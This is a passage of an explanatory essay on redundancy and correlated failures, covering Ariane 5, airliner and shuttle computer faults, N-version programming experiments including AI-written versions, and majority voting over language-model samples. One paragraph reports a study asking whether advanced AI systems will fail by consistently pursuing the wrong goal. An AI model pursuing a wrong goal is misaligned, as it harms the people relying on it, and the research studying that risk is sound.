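Computers connected to the same wire can still receive different values, because a faulty sender can put a weak signal on the wire that some read as 0 and others as 1. Even a successful exchange only ensures that the computers use the same value. If the sensor is wrong, they agree on a wrong value, so an important measurement also needs several sensors.

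### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after ignition on 4 June 1996. It had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one running alongside as a standby, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single conversion in that software, which turned a number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path with a much higher horizontal velocity early in flight, so the number was too large. The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason at most 72 milliseconds later.

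Neither unit had a broken part. The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any software error, because its designers had planned for random hardware failures, for which switching to a backup makes sense. In coding terms, the shutdown should have been an erasure, but it was in effect a flip, because the active unit transmitted a diagnostic pattern that the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer then swung the nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned sideways into the airflow.

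In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction would have to be 1 for this fault, since both units ran the same program on almost the same data. Additional copies would have failed too. The code aligned the instruments before lift-off and had no use afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement for Ariane 4 that no longer applied.

Engineers had several chances to catch the problem. They had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to limit the processor's workload and because they believed the others would stay within range. They also ran many simulations of complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the two units. The Board concluded that a ground test with realistic signals would have exposed the fault. It advised engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.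 It also recommended, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate.

### Flight controls in airliners

Some airliner designers use processors of different makes, so that a design flaw in one cannot affect all of them. Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors, and the engineers used different compilers to translate the program for them. This protects against flaws in a chip or a compiler but not in the program itself. Different processors would not have saved Ariane 5, because the number that caused the failure was too large for 16 bits on any processor. Separately written programs might have done better, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

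Different chips don't protect against Byzantine faults either. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, writes that the 777's cockpit system, which he helped design at Honeywell, has full protection against them. The plane's flight controls have only a mechanism similar to signed messages, with less provable coverage. The designers of the flight controls, he writes, learned of the problem too late, when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for a full exchange.

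The Airbus A330 has three primary flight control computers, each with a command channel and a monitoring channel that check each other. On 14 June 2020 all three shut down almost simultaneously as a China Airlines A330 landed in Taipei with 87 people on board. According to Aviation Safety Network, Taiwanese investigators found that the two channels in each computer were poorly synchronised at that moment, so they could read the pilot's pedal movements at slightly different times. At touchdown, the rudder commands from the first computer's channels differed by more than the permitted amount, and that computer shut down. Control passed to the next computer and then to the last, and each shut down for the same reason. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, automatic brakes and reverse thrust. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway.

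Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that Lamport's solution would have prevented the incident. Lamport and colleagues had warned that healthy processors can read different values from a healthy input if it changes during the reading. This differs from the textbook case, in which a component sends out conflicting values. The incident was also a common-mode failure, because three copies of one design went through the same landing and received the same pedal movements. If their failures had been independent, losing all three within moments would have been extremely unlikely.

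Daniels also sees a variant of the Byzantine Generals problem in an incident on an Airbus A320, whose pilots selected reverse thrust and then decided to take off again. Each engine had its own controller, and each controller got its information from a different landing-gear unit (Daniels, 2023, *Another instance of the Byzantine Generals problem?*). One controller registered the aircraft as already flying and didn't send the command to stow its reverser. According to *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320* (Daniels, 2024), the aircraft veered left but became airborne just before the edge of the runway.

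### A cracked diode in the space shuttle

A fault on the space shuttle matches the theory more closely. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a fault on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124, in which the shuttle's four main computers disagreed although all four were healthy. First, one computer disagreed with the other three (3–1). Three seconds later, another disagreed with all the rest (2–1–1), and while engineers were looking for the cause, the last two split as well (1–1–1–1).

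The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all four computers. As the crack widened, some pulses on the data line weakened. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so each stopped detecting the weak pulses at a different point. Lamport and colleagues had described this kind of fault, a weak signal on a shared wire, in 1982. Four computers can tolerate one Byzantine fault only if they run the right procedure, and NASA says the shuttle's fault-handling software was not correctly designed for such faults. About 25 years before this failure, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to a data line in the laboratory, and the four computers had split two against two.

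Researchers have also produced Byzantine faults on purpose, by bombarding a controller chip for TTP/C, a data network for cars and aircraft, with heavy ions. Byzantine faults caused several system failures in many thousands of runs. The damaged chip usually sent its messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message and those with slower clocks rejected it, which split the network into two groups that stopped communicating with each other.

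### From incidents to rates

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure mode exists, and investigators reproduced the Ariane 5 failure in simulation. But one incident gives very little information about how often the failure happens. If investigators know the exact number of flights and find one event, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of events in that many flights runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is about 200 times the lowest.

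The count is also unreliable. Driscoll writes that a colleague found an earlier Byzantine failure among the same A330 components, in a report whose authors had not recognised it as Byzantine. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, summarises another series of Byzantine incidents that almost grounded a type of fly-by-wire airliner. Engineers can learn from such cases which faults to design for, but they cannot calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of known cases by the number of flights.

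A clean record isn't strong evidence either, unless it is very long. In the worked example, the shared cause occurred once in a thousand missions. It would take about 3,000 missions without a shared failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, and all of them would have to be under the conditions in which the machine will be used. The Ariane software had worked well on the earlier rocket, but the same conversion would have failed on every flight along Ariane 5's path.

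## Experiments with separately written programs

The backup unit on Ariane 5 ran the same program as the active one, so it failed in the same way. *N-version programming* tries to prevent this by having N teams write the program separately. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed it in 1978 as a software counterpart to N-modular redundancy. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) summarise the scheme in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the teams work from one requirements document, all the versions run in parallel on each input, and a majority vote or a similar rule chooses the output.

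The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avižienis called it, was that programmers who work independently will rarely make mistakes that cause similar errors at the same point in two versions. If so, each version could be tested less, because the vote would remove most of the remaining errors. One enthusiast suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, which disconnected if they disagreed for long enough. Swedish railways had a similar pair, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

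### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently, where a *failure* is a wrong output. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a Pascal program to the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

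Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold version's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

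Studying at the same university doesn't explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one of their versions failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This shared mistake caused at least 71 failures in each of their versions, but the failures coincided on only eight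 inputs. Conversely, some versions failed together because of apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the program.

### The dispute over method

Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They called the programming "casual" and argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the mistakes before the programs were accepted. They also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for the versions to differ. Their study at UCLA used a 64-page specification for a flight controller, and six teams wrote the program in six languages. Among the 82 mistakes removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Another critic argued that Knight and Leveson had defined failure too broadly, because a vote gives a wrong output only if the versions make similar errors.

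About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that a voter compares outputs, so a count of identical mistakes in the code does not show how often versions fail together. The UCLA study had not reported failure rates or tested for independence. They also argued that its specification was long because it dictated the algorithms, which made the versions more alike. They added that a system also fails if it gives no output when it needs one. They repeated the vote separately for each output value and got the same results.

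A NASA-led group provided the best evidence against the objection about method. It tested 20 programs written with a process close to the one used at UCLA, with one of the critics, John Kelly, taking part, and it also rejected independence. Better methods might still reduce the number of shared mistakes, but nobody had compared two development processes on the same problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their program, and said that N-version programming might still be useful.

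The dispute mattered because aircraft must be very reliable. The usual requirement is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. Testing the assumption directly would require observing joint failures that are supposed to happen less than once in a billion hours.

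### Why separate teams fail together

A theory published a year before the experiment explains how teams that never communicate can still fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might produce. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input x. If two teams work independently, their programs are two independent draws, so both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². In use, the input is random too. The probability of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

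P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The second step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so E[θ]² would be the joint failure rate if two versions failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

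Here are two programming problems on which an average version fails equally often:

| | All inputs equally hard | All the difficulty in 1% of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty θ | 0.005 everywhere | 0.5 on 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere |
| One version fails | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| E[θ]² | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Var(θ) | 0 | 0.002475 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| Majority of three fails | 0.000075 | 0.005 |

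Joint failures are 100 times more likely in the second case. Versions fail there only on hard inputs, so if one version fails, the probability that the other also fails rises from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent. A vote of three is then no better than a single version, because on hard inputs each version independently fails half the time, and so does the majority.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairs of versions failed together on an average of 13 of the million inputs. The square of the average failure rate would give only 0.5 joint failures, so nearly all of them come from the variance term.

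In this theory, adding versions can also increase the failure rate. Suppose the difficulty θ is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs, 0.6 on another 0.1 per cent, and zero on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.0016 and a majority of seven with probability 0.00074. With more versions the failure rate rises again, towards 0.001, because a large group almost always gets the hardest inputs wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their own example, where seven versions were also the best number. They proved that voting cannot increase the average failure rate if no input has a difficulty above one half. This condition is much weaker than independence, but the number of versions needed can still be high. In another of their examples, no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. Reducing the failure rate to one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough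 if failures were independent.

All these results are averages over the programs that teams might write. A particular pair of versions can do much better or worse, and a company with two or three versions cannot estimate θ from them.

### Versions that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If one team has to use method A and the other method B, for example different programming languages or testing procedures, each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail is then

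E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1 per cent of inputs and zero elsewhere. The versions never fail together if the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, and they fail together 100 times as often as independent versions would if the sets are identical. Joint failures match the independent rate when just 1 per cent of each set is shared, so two methods can have almost entirely different weaknesses and still fail together as often as independent versions would.

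Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite the flight control software of the Airbus A320 as an industrial use of deliberately different methods. They also describe slightly changing the input as a cheaper source of difference. When Ammann and Knight did this with inputs on which the 1986 programs had failed, the probability that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the mistake.

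### The same program, written by AI

N-version programming was always expensive, because N versions cost roughly N times as much to write as one. Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs on their own, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems running 23 models. Each combination wrote the missile program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

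Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. There were 419 joint failures within each language and only 429 in total, so most must have occurred on the same inputs in each language.

Most of the failures came from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one, whose diameter is the distance between the two outer points. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a shared misunderstanding of geometry.

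Changing the language or the agent did not prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. In 81 of the 146 pairs of versions that were in different languages and both had failures, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the languages were not different enough as methods to have different difficulty functions.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. On average, a group failed on 130.99 inputs, compared with 387.44 for a single version, and 11,844 groups never failed. Of those, 10,296 had at least two flawless versions, which guarantees a correct majority. Voting removed every failure in 1,548 of the other 7,000 groups. The average for single versions depends heavily on one program that failed 10,469 times, almost always alone. Without it, the average would be about 173. Voting was very effective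 against that program's failures, but much less effective against the mistake that many versions shared.

### Help without independence

A test of independence compares the number of joint failures with the number that chance would produce. Whether redundancy helps depends on a different comparison, between the failures of the vote and those of a single version. Both experiments failed the first test, but voting helped in both:

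| Average failures per million inputs | One version | Vote of three | Vote of three if failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 702 | 37 | about 1 |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 versions | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

In the 1986 experiment, voting among students' programs reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 600. The AI-written versions failed less often individually than the students' versions, but their votes failed more often. The students' mistakes were spread more widely, whereas the published totals for the AI-written versions fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on another ten. Under that pattern, the difficulty of each of the 419 inputs, meaning the share of versions that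 fail on it, would be about 0.375, and a vote of three versions would be wrong almost a third of the time.

Since 18 is less than half of 48, a vote among all the AI-written versions would have been right on every input. A vote among all 27 of the 1986 versions would also have been right on every input, because no more than eight ever failed together. But if 25 of the 48 AI-written versions had used the wrong circle, their vote would have been wrong on all 419 inputs.

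Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieves across many problems. They had twelve models, none of them among the largest frontier systems, write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. A solution, or a vote among several, counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Their measure is

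(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

A value of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have if the versions failed independently, and 0 means that it gave no improvement. The value was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.91 for five; with independent failures, it would have risen to roughly 0.95.

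The choice of model mattered most. When all the versions came from one model, the measure fell to 0.27 for three versions and 0.24 for five. Using only one language lowered it only to 0.37, and using only one style of prompt hardly changed it. The most complementary pair of models reached 0.69 with five versions. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair, which included that model, scored 0.97. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' data, none of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. Voting protects users who don't know which version is best, but a user who does know may be better off using that version alone.

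The researchers had removed problems that almost every model solved or almost none did, so these figures apply to problems of moderate difficulty. Their calculation for independent failures also treats every test as equally hard. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some tests cause many programs to fail at once. Failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones.

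Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The task was to work out how values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of the layout.

None of these experiments produced enough data to show whether several versions are a better investment than one good one. Littlewood and colleagues describe a study with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the first one's failures. Spending the same money on testing the first version might have achieved less, because each further round of testing tends to find rarer mistakes.

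### The shared specification

In each experiment, the researchers checked the versions' outputs against those of a reference program. This comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the reference shares with all the versions. Knight and Leveson noted that such a mistake would strengthen their case against independence, because it would mean more joint failures. It would also weaken the case for voting, because the vote would be wrong on those inputs too.

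A defensible reading of the specification can also be counted as a mistake if the reference program follows a different one. The missile specification doesn't make clear whether a program should compare the inside or the outside angle formed by three points. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results with the required rounding. Some versions written by a Gemini model used the outside angle, and Ron and colleagues' reference program used the inside one, so the experiment recorded failures. If most of the versions had used the outside angle, a vote would have produced answers that were counted as wrong but that the specification arguably allows.

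People often suggest that a shared specification causes many of the shared mistakes, but The Shape of Code reports no known published study that measures this. In an earlier experiment, Kelly and Avižienis used three specifications in different notations, but one person wrote all three. Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with precise specifications and still found many shared failures, so ambiguous specifications cannot be the whole explanation.

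Separate teams also give no protection against a requirement that is wrong. On Ariane 5, another team might have avoided the overflow. But the specification required a unit to shut down after any software error, so every team would have followed that rule. Boeing decided against separately written programs for the 777 partly because of errors in requirements. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against such errors.

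## Experiments that sample one language model many times

A company with two or three versions of a program cannot estimate how hard each input is. Researchers can do this easily with a language model, because generating another answer takes little computing time. They can ask the same question 50 times and count the wrong answers.

### Independent samples with correlated errors

Samples for the same prompt are independent because each uses fresh random numbers. On a given question, a wrong answer in one sample doesn't make a wrong answer in the next any more likely. Across a set of questions, though, the errors are correlated, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together. If one sample gets a randomly chosen question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next sample is also more likely to be wrong.

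Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the size of this correlation. Let p be the probability that a sample is right on a given question, and p̄ the average of p over all the questions. The pairwise error correlation is then

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

This is the variance term from Eckhardt and Lee's theory, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 1 − p as the difficulty function. It is 0 if all the questions are equally hard and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong.

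Copies of one model are highly correlated, but by the formula they are maximally correlated only when repeated sampling never changes whether an answer is right, as at temperature zero. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) describes copies of one model as "a maximally correlated ensemble", but its measurements agree with the formula. Two small Qwen models had a ρ of 1.00 at temperature zero and between 0.58 and 0.94 at temperature 0.7, depending on the model and the task. Fortuna and Bertalanič found values from 0.53 to 0.97 in 13 models of up to 20 billion parameters. In Ferreira's arithmetic test, the larger Qwen model was more accurate than the smaller one, but its answers varied less and its ρ was higher (0.92 against 0.58), so a vote had less to correct.

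### What a vote converges to

With enough samples, a vote returns the model's most common answer to each question. The vote's accuracy on a set of questions therefore approaches the share for which that answer is right, which can be higher or lower than the accuracy of a single sample.

Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers, and is right with probability 0.7 on 80 per cent of them and 0.3 on the rest. A single sample is right 62 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many samples is right 80 per cent of the time. If the model is instead right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, a single sample is right 65 per cent of the time, but a majority vote over many samples is right only 50 per cent of the time.

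| Samples in the vote | 0.7 on 80% of questions, 0.3 on the rest | 0.9 on half the questions, 0.4 on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, accuracy rises slightly and then falls as samples are added, as it can with program versions in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. A trial with three samples would therefore be a misleading guide to the accuracy of a hundred.

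The correlation limits how far voting can move accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, a large vote changes the probability of being right from p to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and this change is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all questions gives Fortuna and Bertalanič's bound: voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most

2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ).

The limit is 11 percentage points for a model that is right half the time and has a ρ of 0.78, the average in the experiments.

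But ρ doesn't determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Both papers use it to calculate an effective number of independent samples, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. Ferreira puts this number into the formula for a jury of independent voters and treats the result as a lower bound on the accuracy of a vote. The model in the right-hand column is a counterexample. Its ρ is 0.27, so it has at most 3.6 effective samples, for which the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.73, but the actual limit is 0.50. The formula treats every question as having average difficulty, so it doesn't account for the questions on which voting lowers accuracy.

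Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the modal-answer limit on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They used up to 90 samples per question to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes among 1 to 30 samples. The predictions were off by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Some agreement was inevitable, because the predictions and the votes used many of the same samples.

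Voting added very little in these experiments. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, going from 2 samples to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 points, and the largest gain on any of the five problem sets was 1.3 points. Yet a single sample was right on 34 per cent of the GSM8K problems, while at least one of 30 samples was right on 54 per cent. The extra right answers were in the minority, so only a verifier could have picked them out.

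The gains were small partly because the prompts required the final answer before the explanation. On a problem about heating a house with logs, a Llama model answered 6 and then worked out the correct answer, 4, in its explanation. Two of the 13 models reason before answering regardless of the prompt. They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 samples, while the other models' results ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 1.0.

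When the samples could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on GSM8K nearly doubled. The gain was almost the same with one other sample to read (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). Much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, although Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test a model revising alone. Ferreira compared three such methods, including debate, with a simple vote that used the same amount of computing. All three methods scored 50 per cent and the vote scored 52 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

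### Self-consistency then and now

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, models made many scattered mistakes. Wang's team drew 40 samples per question and compared the most common answer with a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely token. Voting improved the arithmetic of all four models they tested. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

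Companies now train many models to write long reasoning before they answer, and these models make far fewer errors for a vote to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right 98 per cent of the time, a vote among three samples 99.2 per cent, and a vote among fifteen 99.6 per cent. Loo considers this too small a gain for fifteen times the computing. But the vote among fifteen removed four out of five errors, which could be worthwhile where a wrong answer has serious consequences. That ratio is imprecise, because the improvement comes from at most eight problems.

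*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compares models that reason with models that don't. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other tests, voting removed 16 per cent of the reasoning models' errors and 9 per cent of the others'.

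The study also compared the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so that nothing else about them differed. Reasoning hurt voting by making wrong answers more alike. In the larger model, the probability that two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also helped voting by making wrong answers rarer. Averaged over both models and five tests, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent.

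Voting still helps on harder problems. In *OMIBench* (2026), a test with olympiad problems that each involve several images, scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of samples doubled, up to 16.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised the average accuracy of a Qwen model from 34 to 37 per cent and of a Llama model from 27 to 31 per cent, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. The average can still rise because the gains can be larger than the losses. If the right answer has probability 0.1 and isn't the most probable answer, voting can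 lower the chance of choosing it by at most 10 percentage points. If it has probability 0.4 and is the most probable answer, voting can raise that chance by up to 60 points. Neither model was trained to reason at length, and before voting both had accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### Deceptive questions and abstention

A question can be hard because the model can't narrow down the answer or because one wrong answer is plausible. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measures each kind of difficulty with a probability. *Bewilderment*, η, is the probability that a sample gives one of many scattered wrong answers. *Deceptiveness*, δ, is the probability that a sample gives the most tempting wrong answer, given that it doesn't give one of the scattered ones. A sample is therefore correct with probability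 (1 − η)(1 − δ).

If no scattered answer is more common than the tempting one, a vote over many samples is right whenever δ is below one half, however high η is. For example, such a vote is almost always right when η = 0.6 and δ = 0.3, although each sample has a 28 per cent chance of being right, but it is almost always wrong when η = 0 and δ = 0.6, although that chance rises to 40 per cent.

A voter can also decline to answer unless enough samples agree. In coding terms, this turns some flips into erasures, which a person or a better model can handle. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the share of questions that get an answer the *yield*, and the share of those answers that are right the *trust*. Requiring more votes cannot raise the yield or the number of right answers, but it raises the trust if wrong answers tend to have less support.

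In their experiments it did. They asked a Llama model to extract three facts about heart function from 500 clinical reports. Voting without a threshold raised accuracy by 0 to 4 percentage points. Strict thresholds raised trust from 0.94 to 0.98 for one fact, from 0.85 to 0.94 for another, and from 0.70 to 0.93 for the third. In a test of multiplication without written working, voting did not improve accuracy, but a strict threshold raised trust from 0.61 to 0.88.

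Abstention works less well on questions that are hard for the model, because a deceptive question can pass any threshold. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for a course. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in about three quarters of the cases. The majority answer was right in 52 per cent of those cases, compared with 48 per cent overall, so high agreement was hardly any evidence that an answer was right. In Bahuguna's experiment, the answers with the most agreement were right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama.

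Agreement among samples can still be used to save computation. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of eight samples give it, and otherwise takes a vote of 64 samples. For both models, the rule's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of that from always using 64 samples, and it needed about a third fewer samples.

A vote can also give more weight to samples in which the model appears more confident. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways of doing this on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Weighting changed the result in 1.5 per cent of cases, and the weighted answer was better in just over half of those.

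### Bias and variance

Averaging numerical answers has a similar limit. Suppose a model's estimates of some quantity scatter around a value that is off by b, with variance σ². The average of N independent samples then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/N.

The scatter shrinks as N grows, but the *bias*, b, stays the same. Ferreira compares this to averaging readings from several voltmeters of the same make, which reduces the noise but not an error in the factory's calibration.

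Fortuna and Bertalanič measured bias and scatter on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The typical bias was about a factor of 100, and the typical scatter about a factor of 6. Measured in powers of ten, bias accounted for 87 per cent of the squared error, so even an unlimited number of samples could remove only 13 per cent. Some of the reference answers were implausible, including one that gave a person 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors. Without the 144 most doubtful problems, bias still accounted for 82 per cent of the squared error.

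In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the same split to AI errors in general. They ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically, which would appear as variance. They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error and measure it with at least 30 samples per question. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. They were also more incoherent in long answers than in short answers to the same question.

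These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The study behind that finding compared models with reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Switching reasoning on can make a model's wrong answers more alike even if its answers vary most when it reasons longest.

To test whether combining samples helps, Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question. They divided the samples into groups of up to 32 and averaged the probabilities that each group gave to the answer options. As the formula predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias did not change. The bias stays the same because an average of independent samples has the same expected value as a single sample.

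A vote goes one step further than an average, because it picks the option with the largest share. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose there are two options:

| | Right with probability 0.6 | Right with probability 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared bias | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total error of one sample | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Error after averaging many samples | 0.16 | 0.36 |
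| Error after a vote among many samples | 0 | 1 |

Averaging removes the variance and leaves the bias. Voting also removes the variance, but it rounds the result to entirely right or entirely wrong, so it can correct a moderate bias but makes a larger one worse.

Both methods require the model to attempt the task several times from the same starting point. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impossible when an AI system acts in the world, because many actions cannot be undone.

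### Making answers countable

Before counting votes, a program has to extract the final answer from each sample, a step that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes in the formula for self-consistency. It usually also converts the answers to a standard form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer.

Every sample goes through the same extraction program, so a mistake in that program is a common-mode failure. The program that Fortuna and Bertalanič first used did not recognise exponents written as superscripts, so it would have read 3 × 10⁸ as 3. This affected 16 per cent of one model's answers to the Fermi problems. More samples would not have helped, because the program would have misread them in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected the program and extracted all the answers again.

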